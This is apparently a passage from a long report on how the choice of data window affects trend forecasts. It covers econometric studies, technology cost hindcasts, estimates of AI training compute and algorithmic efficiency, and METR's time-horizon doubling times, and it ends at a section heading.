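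Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, found a stronger case for keeping all the data. When he forecast US inflation after the break of the early 1980s, rolling windows, exponential weights and averaging over windows gave errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than the full record did. The differences were smaller for output growth after the 2008 financial crisis.

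The formula for a simple mean helps explain why old data can be so useful just after a break. With 40 old observations and one new one, keeping all the old data reduces the error unless the shift is larger than about one standard deviation of a single observation. But Hännikäinen's inflation result comes from one break in one country, and the British evidence shows that the full record isn't always better.

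### Gradual change

*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) develops a method for series that change gradually, with no single break date.

A simple mean again shows the trade-off. Let the true average rise by a small amount g each period. The mean of the last R observations then lags behind the current average by about gR/2, so its squared error is roughly

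g²R²/4 + s²/R

The expected forecast error is smallest when the window length in years, R, equals the cube root of 2s²/g², where s is the noise and g is the amount by which yearly growth rises each year. If yearly growth rises by 0.05 doublings each year and the noise is 0.5, the best window is about six years. If growth rises twice as fast, the best window is a little under four years.

Inoue and colleagues proved that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record, so a record eight times as long needs a window four times as long. Their proof assumes that a given total change is spread over the whole record, so a longer record means slower change per period. If g stays the same as the record grows, the calculation above gives the same window for any T.

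The rule doesn't set the number of years to use, because that depends on the unknown speed of change. Inoue and colleagues therefore start by testing whether the model's coefficients are constant, and use all the data if they detect no change. Otherwise they estimate the current coefficients by fitting a model in which the coefficients change linearly over time. They then choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one from those estimates. On US data this improved forecasts of output growth more than forecasts of inflation, where the coefficients had varied less. The test has little power in a short and noisy record, so a forecaster will often keep all the data even when growth is changing.

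### Fifty-three technologies

Economic series such as inflation mostly fluctuate around a level, but technology forecasters usually have to project a steep trend many years ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well such projections work in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant rate of improvement, more than half of which were chemicals. Annual cost declines ranged from about 2% for milk to 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing. They used the full records to decide which technologies to keep, so they left out some, such as nuclear electricity, that a forecaster at the time might have expected to improve.

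Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift and tested it by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. At each date they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year of the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They found that the random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons.

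The expected error follows from two independent sources. If the forecaster estimates drift from m yearly changes, each with variance s², the estimate has variance s²/m. Projecting it h years ahead multiplies the mistake by h and its variance by h². New shocks over those h years add a variance of s² each. The total is

s² × (h + h²/m)

For a ten-year forecast, the error variance is 30s² with five past changes and 15s² with twenty. New shocks account for 10s² in both cases, which more old data cannot reduce. Error in the estimated drift contributes 20s² with five changes but only 5s² with twenty. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

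The forecaster also has to estimate s, and a short window can make the noise look smaller than it is. When the squared error is divided by the estimated variance rather than the true variance, its expected value is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five past changes and 1.12 for twenty.

If drift changed in the past, keeping the old data adds bias, which also grows with the horizon. In the example with four old and four new observations, s = 1 and a ten-year forecast, discarding the old data gives an expected squared error of 35. Keeping them gives 28.75 if drift shifted by 0.5, and 47.5 if it shifted by 1. The best window is the same for every horizon because h² multiplies both the squared bias and the estimation variance, but a poor choice adds more error to a long-range forecast.

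### What the hindcasts found

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated shocks, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Their extended model has the same form as Campbell and Mankiw's example of fading shocks in US output, but adds a fraction θ of the previous year's shock instead of subtracting it. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the technology errors well. At that value, a shock eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its initial effect.

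The correction raises the variance of a ten-year forecast from 30s² to about 51s² with five past changes, and from 15s² to about 27s² with twenty. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would therefore publish intervals that were too narrow. The longer window still cuts the variance nearly in half.

When Farmer and Lafond varied the window, errors fell steadily as it grew from four past changes to sixteen, roughly as they would if drift had been constant. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test more than sixteen, but the pattern looked similar in those that did. Old data were therefore generally worth keeping for these costs. Over horizons longer than 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough for that comparison.

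Faster-improving technologies were also noisier, with s roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms. At a rate of 0.5 a year, close to that of transistors, s would be 0.40. A ten-year forecast based on twenty past changes, with correlated shocks, would then have a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about eight in either direction.

Adding production data did not remove the large errors. *Wright's law* relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When a forecast based on time missed badly, the one based on production usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

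### Breaks that have not happened yet

Pesaran and Timmermann's methods deal with past breaks. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break will occur during the forecast period, and note that a forecaster who drops this assumption needs a probability distribution for the model's coefficients after the next break. Choosing a better window improves the estimate of current growth, but does not help estimate the chance that growth will change next year.

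Farmer and Lafond's model also assumes constant drift, but they set θ by comparing the model's expected errors with those of real forecasts, some of which missed because of breaks. Their forecast intervals therefore allow for breaks of about the size and frequency found in the 53 technologies. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series instead, the average was only about 0.25, so part of the increase to 0.63 may reflect changes in drift, though such short series give poor estimates of θ. For solar modules, they used 33 past changes and estimated a chance of about 5% that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price.

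Intervals like these may still understate the chance of a rare, very large jump. For solar modules, an outcome 20s better than forecast after ten years would mean a price about 20 times lower than expected. With twenty past changes, correlated shocks and a known s, a normal distribution gives an outcome at least this good a probability of about one in 17,000. If jumps of size 20s occurred once a century on average, the probability would be about 5%.

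Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of such extreme errors. A typical cost record in their data spans only ten to forty years, so it probably wouldn't include a once-a-century jump. But the 53 records together cover about 1,000 years of data, in which about ten such jumps should have appeared. This is some evidence that jumps this large are rarer than once a century in ordinary technologies. It applies to AI only if AI progress is about as prone to jumps as the costs of chemicals, electronics and energy were.

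## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency: series with a few large steps

Published estimates of how fast training compute grew after 2012 range from a doubling every 3.4 months to less than one doubling every two years. The analysts used many of the same well-known systems, but they covered different years and treated two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, differently.

### OpenAI's 2018 estimate

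OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart starts with AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017 that used about 300,000 times as much compute, or 18 doublings in 61 months. The chart includes only results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate the compute used.

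Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations. AlexNet processed 1.2 million images 90 times, which took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. For other papers, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that the chips ran at a third of their capacity. Both methods gave nearly the same figure for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size in one endpoint is at most 1.6 doublings out of 18, so it would change the doubling time by only about 0.3 months, much less than the choice of systems changed it.

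An addendum extended the record back to 1959. From then until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. Combining the periods before and after 2012 gives a doubling time of about 16 months for 1959 to 2017, which matches neither period.

OpenAI thought the fast trend could last several more years, but expected cost to limit it eventually. By its figures, the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, a single training run would have needed the world's entire annual hardware budget after five years. Even if performance per dollar had improved by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in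 AI* gives for the years since 2023, that would have been delayed by only about a year. The 2018 rate could therefore describe a few years of catching up, but not a whole decade.

### Separating the eras and the largest models

By 2021, growth in training compute seemed to have stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that compute took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Much of the contrast with OpenAI's faster trend comes from AlphaGo Zero's position in the data. Its very high value makes the trend steeper in OpenAI's window, where it came at the end, and flatter in the later comparison, where it came near the start.

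Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards for what they called regular-scale models. They identified a separate group of large-scale models from late 2015, starting with an early version of AlphaGo. These used about 100 times as much compute as the regular models, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months. Companies with large budgets trained them, at an estimated cost of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

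To separate the two groups, Sevilla and colleagues calculated how far the logarithm of each system's compute was above the average for systems published at about the same time. They counted a system as large-scale if the gap was at least 0.76 standard deviations, a threshold they chose to match the large models they had already picked out by eye. Zivot and Andrews's objection to Perron's break dates applies here too, since Sevilla and colleagues had seen the data before choosing the threshold. But with lower thresholds, the doubling time stayed between 10 and 12 months for large-scale models and between 6 and 7 months for regular models.

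Sevilla and colleagues also repeated the calculation for OpenAI's window. Using all 31 of their systems from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Removing the large-scale models lengthened it to 4.5 months, while extending the window to February 2022 lengthened it to 5.7 months, with or without those models. The extra years made more difference than the outliers. The 95% interval for the 3.7-month estimate ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so the original five years of data were also consistent with a 5.7-month doubling time.

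Training compute doubled every 4.5 months between December 2017 and February 2022, so both halves of the record show faster growth than the whole. The line fitted to the earlier half ends at about 10²¹ operations, while the line fitted to the later half starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 20 lower. A forecaster who used only the slopes of the two halves would miss this drop and overestimate growth across the full period.

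### How two Go programs changed the trend

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with about three times as many models. It found that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Growth had slowed around 2018 among frontier models, which it defined as those in the top ten by compute at release. After the slowdown, compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded, or 3.3-fold if they are included. Over ten years, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of 11.

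Most of that sensitivity comes from the kind of break the model allows. The figure of 3.3 comes from a trend that can change slope but can't jump, so the line has to pass near the two very high points of 2017 and then rise slowly. When Epoch AI also allowed a jump and kept the Go programs, the estimate of recent growth rose to 4.4-fold. Dropping the two programs therefore gives nearly the same slope as keeping them and modelling a jump. The data aren't enough to determine which kind of break occurred. On a score that balances fit against complexity, a jump did better with the Go programs included, and a slope change did very slightly better without them.

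Epoch AI said it left them out because they are untypical of modern machine learning, with most of their compute going into simulating games to produce training data. It still excluded both as outliers in a later analysis. That is reasonable for estimating the growth of language-model training, but it also removes from the record the clearest case of a company suddenly spending far more than the trend implied, which is the kind of event a forecaster of jumps wants to count.

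| Analysis | Years | Models kept | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original post | 2012–2017 | 15 well-known systems with high compute for their time | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | Older headline results | About 24 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–2017 | 31 milestone systems of all sizes | 3.7 months |
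| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale models | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | Notable models of all sizes | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Top ten at release, without the two Go programs | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Top ten at release, with the two Go programs | 7.0 months |

The size of the outlier, AlphaGo Zero, is uncertain. OpenAI puts it at about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, while Epoch AI's list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, roughly 200 times less, possibly because the lower figure leaves out the simulated games. With the lower figure as the endpoint, compute doubled every 5.8 months after AlexNet, almost exactly the long-run rate. But AlphaGo Zero would then no longer be the largest system of its time. Google's translation system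 of September 2016 used about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, and compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet and that system. Growth up to 2016 was therefore fast whichever figure for AlphaGo Zero is correct.

### What the 2018 rate implied

The next table starts from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and extends it at two rates, a doubling every 3.4 months and a doubling every 5.7 months, the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for regular-scale models. It compares the results with Epoch AI's estimates for three models, each the largest on Epoch's list when released.

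| Model | Estimated compute | Forecast at 3.4 months | Forecast at 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁵ (270 times too high) | 6 × 10²⁴ (21 times too high) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁸ (3,700 times too high) | 4 × 10²⁶ (18 times too high) |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³¹ (45,000 times too high) | 1 × 10²⁸ (22 times too high) |

With a 3.4-month doubling time, the error keeps growing because the rate is wrong. With a 5.7-month doubling time, the error stays near a factor of 20 for five years, so the rate is about right and only the starting level is wrong. On this measure, AlphaGo Zero was about 20 times above the path that later models followed, and the excess was temporary. A forecaster in 2018 who treated it as a permanent jump would have been too high by that factor in every later year, and one who treated it as part of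 a new growth rate would have been wrong by a factor of thousands within six years.

The slower rate comes from data up to 2022, so GPT-4 and Grok 4 test it on later systems, but the GPT-3 row isn't a real test. Starting from Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero would make the 5.7-month forecasts 10 to 12 times too low instead, so one unusual system is a poor starting point with either figure.

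GPT-3 turned out to be a better starting point. Epoch AI extended its compute at fourfold and fivefold a year, which gave 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But those growth rates came partly from later data. In the data available before GPT-3, compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Forecasts for March 2023 based on those rates would have ranged from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵. That range includes GPT-4, but its upper end is more than eight times its lower end, even though the forecast covers less than three years.

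### Training compute up to 2026

In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The central estimate is close to the growth rate for regular-scale models from 2010 to 2022, so the long window would have worked well for forecasting in this case.

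The record is least reliable for its most recent year. In mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, from July 2025. But developers have not disclosed training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, and some of them may have been larger. Fivefold annual growth would have implied a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. If nobody had trained a larger model than Grok 4 by then, the largest run would have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since GPT-3, compared with 4.2 a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

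According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI released it about six months later. A series that tracks each company's latest flagship would fall at that point, while a series that tracks the largest run so far would stay flat. Epoch AI lists an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 but none for GPT-5.

Analysts can fill such gaps only with weaker evidence. In a comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI inferred the compute of 11 important models from their benchmark scores and described those estimates as more speculative than most. The method assumes that the usual relationship between compute and performance still holds. If a new training technique raised scores without more compute, the forecaster would wrongly record a jump in training compute instead of algorithmic efficiency.

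At least one source of growth in training compute, longer training runs, has a foreseeable limit. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If they don't compensate with more chips, annual compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. A forecast fitted to any past window would miss this slowdown, because the limit has not yet affected the data.

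### Compute needed for a fixed result

Developers can also get more from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

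Shorter windows gave faster rates. OpenAI reported that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with eight times less compute. At these rates, efficiency doubled about every six months in the first case and every four months in the second. But each window runs from one famous system to a famous successor, so it contains a large improvement and little else. If translation efficiency had then stayed flat for four years, the same 61-fold gain would have averaged one doubling every 14 months over the full seven years.

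In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly algorithmic efficiency improved in language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results, separating the effects of model size and training data from improvement over time. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) times the amount of training text, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Ho and colleagues could add efficiency gains in the same way. They estimated that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (median), with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, that interval implies a gain of 340-fold at the slow end and about 100-million-fold at the fast end.

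### Why newer estimates are higher

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already had. The median of the paper's estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 was 16-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months, while the title gives 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

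Most other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three with halving times of six to eight months. Part of the gap comes from the different time windows. If efficiency rose 2.7-fold a year for eleven years and 16-fold a year for the next two, the thirteen-year average would be about 3.5-fold a year, so the long and short estimates could both be correct for their own periods.

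Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the choice of models. Ho and colleagues fitted one relationship to their whole sample, while MIRI compared earlier and later models at the same level of capability. A comparison like MIRI's depends heavily on how efficient the earlier model was. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week apart in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used about ten times as much compute. If the first model to reach some level used four times more compute than it needed, that excess alone would double the estimated annual gain over a two-year window, but raise it by only 13% over an eleven-year window.

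Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, may explain even more. Ho and colleagues measured progress in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but benchmark scores also reflect gains from post-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A tenfold gain over two years contributes a factor of 3.2 a year, and removing it would reduce 16-fold annual growth to about fivefold. Spread over eleven years, the same gain would contribute 23% a year. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

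Newer models may also score higher because their developers tuned them for the tests or because test questions leaked into the training data. Those gains would not carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls at least severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Two years of data do not justify treating 16-fold or 60-fold as a new permanent rate.

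### How much came from the transformer

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training, or the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combined improvement was 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped.

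The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2017 compute levels, the advantage was about 77-fold, slightly above the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the transformer.

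At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early form of the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

Until 2022, developers followed advice from 2020 to put most of their extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model then showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed each recommendation while it was current, but they cannot confirm this for many models.

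The 352-fold figure is also a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute level is about a million times the smallest budget used to fit the trend. A small error in how quickly LSTMs improve with compute would change the figure considerably. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and few researchers have studied how to scale them. Still, the two largest changes accounted for most of the total even when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25%.

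Gundlach and colleagues' total is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap may come from better training data, many small improvements, or error in either number. If steady improvement accounted for all of it, the transformer would still supply 59% of the gain, measured in doublings. They cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, which would eliminate the gap. But Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test data quality.

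### What the yearly rate means when steps are rare

The 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings in eleven years, an average of 2.1-fold a year. The average would be about 1.23-fold without the transformer, and 1.09-fold without both the transformer and the change in model size and data. A forecaster who fits a straight line would report 2.1-fold a year, though few individual years may have had that rate.

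But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as developers trained larger models, so some of the measured progress after 2017 came from compute growth rather than new inventions. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Efficiency rises by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but the growth rate is zero when they are compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage stays constant at a factor of two.

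In that example, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the measured advantage over LSTMs by a factor of about 2.2. If compute stopped growing, this part of the efficiency trend would stop too. Forecasting compute and efficiency independently and multiplying the results would therefore understate how much a compute slowdown would affect capabilities. Epoch AI also notes that some algorithmic advances show their full value only at large scale. It puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold for large models, while multi-query attention, another design change, brought no saving in training.

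An average growth rate can hide the effect of rare jumps, as a simplified forecast shows. Suppose efficiency normally improves 1.23-fold a year and a 352-fold jump, like the transformer's, occurs once every eleven years on average, independently of when the last one came. The average growth rate of 2.1-fold a year then predicts a gain of about 1,600-fold over ten years. But there is a 40% chance of no jump, in which case the gain is only about eightfold. There is a 37% chance of one jump, with a gain of about 2,700-fold, and a 23% chance of two or more, with a gain of nearly a million-fold or higher. The 1,600-fold prediction lies between the first two outcomes, and the forecast interval from a smooth trend would not show that an eightfold gain is the most likely single result.

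The frequency in that example is estimated from a single jump in eleven years, so its 95% confidence interval runs from one jump every two years to one every 435 years.

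## METR's time horizons: how the starting date changes the growth rate

In METR's record of AI time horizons, moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured 50% time horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon kept growing from there at its rate since 2019, it would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work, in February 2028. At the rate since 2023 it would reach that length in June 2027, and at the rate since 2024 in January 2027.

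### From task results to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 software and research tasks, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled programmers to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed the task under test conditions, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

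The curve that METR fits to each model's results is logistic, or S-shaped. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. Its predicted chance of success was therefore 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

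Finally, METR fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, using only models that were at the frontier when released. With 11 such models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the trend. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from which models companies happened to release.

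Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon, because the models share much of the error from the choice of tasks. The oldest horizons are rough. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so the team wrote 66 shorter tasks to measure them. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, argues that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The difference is 2.6 doublings in a record that spans more than twelve.

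### Doubling times by starting date

In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger suite, alongside those from the old one. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and the last column uses the new suite:

| Models released | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
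| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Each of these figures is based on few models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and counts 11 models as record-setters in the new version. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because doing so would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools. The new figure for growth since 2019 therefore combines old-suite estimates for models from before 2023 with new-suite estimates for later models.

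The fit since 2024 has the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it. One model's measured horizon can change it noticeably. On the new suite, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. But the interval for GPT-4o runs from 3 to 10 minutes. Starting from 3 minutes would give a doubling time of 83 days, and 10 minutes would give 112 days.

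### Separating the window from the ruler

The doubling times in the table vary with both the data window and the tasks, human completion times and curve that METR uses to measure a model. On the old suite, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 raises the growth rate, in doublings per year, by 80%. Switching to the new suite raises it by another 23%. The window therefore accounts for most of the difference between the doubling times of 196 and 89 days.

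Changing the task suite had a similar effect on the estimate of growth since 2023. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 191 days for that window, close to their long-run figure. Adding ten more months of models, measured on the old suite, lowered it to 165 days. Switching to the new suite then lowered it to 131 days, mostly without any new models. On the old suite, the intervals for the doubling times since 2019 and since 2023 overlapped heavily. The new suite's interval for the period since 2023 lies entirely below the old suite's interval for the period since 2019.

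METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The GPT-4 readings have a large effect on the least-squares slope in the 2023 window because they are near its start. They have little effect in the 2019 window, where they are close to the middle, which helps explain why the long-run doubling time hardly changed.

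METR also switched to different software for running the tests. It judged that this had a relatively small effect on the horizons, although two of the five models it compared did significantly better with the old software.

Errors in the human completion times can also change the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, using annotators' estimates of how long each would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had probably underestimated the easy fixes. Four that they put at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks makes weak models' horizons too short, so progress looks faster than it was.

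Overestimating how long the longest tasks take humans would have the same effect. In the new suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were half as long as estimated, there would be five doublings since GPT-4o instead of six, and the doubling time would rise from 93 to 112 days. The same error would lengthen the doubling time since 2019 by less than a tenth, because it would remove one doubling out of more than twelve.

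In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, enough to lengthen the doubling time between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 from 93 to about 99 days.

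### One line or two

Kwa and colleagues had recommended a formal test for a change in slope if growth stayed above its earlier rate. An independent analyst later ran one on METR's record-setting models, comparing a single straight line with a line that bends once. The bent line always fits at least as well, because a straight line is a special case of it. The analyst therefore used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

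BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared distances from the line, and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, while a bent line has four because it also needs a second slope and a break date. With 15 models, the two extra parameters add 5.4 to the BIC, so the bent line must reduce S by more than about 30% to get the lower BIC. It did so on METR's data.

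The analyst then removed a random 20% of the points, refitted both lines, and repeated this several thousand times. The bent line still fitted better overall. The median break date was 2024.31, or late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35, a span of two and a half months. The 5th percentile was 2023.00 and the 95th was 2024.36.

One commenter with long experience of such regressions had expected the break date to vary by several months. Most of the dates were closer together than that, but the early tail extends 16 months before the median. The true uncertainty is probably larger than this spread, because each trial kept 80% of the same data. For well-behaved estimates, the standard error is about twice the spread from deleting a fifth of the points. The sharp upper limit on the dates falls within days of GPT-4o's release, so it may reflect the position of one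 data point.

Others objected to the BIC. One critic called it arbitrary and suggested starting with explicit odds, such as four to one in favour of a straight line, then updating them on how well each model explains the data. The BIC can approximate that update, since a BIC advantage of D multiplies the odds in a model's favour by about e^(D/2). Starting with those odds, the bent line would need an advantage of at least 2.8 to become more likely than the straight one.

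The BIC also counts the break date as one more parameter, even though the analyst searched for the date that fitted best. Zivot and Andrews raised a similar problem with Perron's break dates for US output. Removing models at random can't reveal errors in the task times either. If METR's long tasks take less time than listed, the recent horizons are all overstated and the bend will appear in almost every trial. The trend could also have a shape other than a straight line or a single bend, and Epoch AI later compared eight curves on its own data.

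A known cause for the break would strengthen the case for starting the window in 2024. The timing counts against the obvious candidate, reasoning models. The first of them, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after nearly all of the estimated break dates, and several earlier models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster line. Commenters suggested that developers had started using reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks before they released reasoning models, and pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time.

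Kwa and colleagues also thought that training models to carry out long sequences of actions might explain the faster growth. They thought this training was more likely to raise the growth rate further, but noted that it could be a one-time boost from easy improvements. In that case, a forecaster who used only data from 2024 onwards would mistake a temporary burst of progress for a permanent change in the growth rate.

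### Testing forecasts from March 2025

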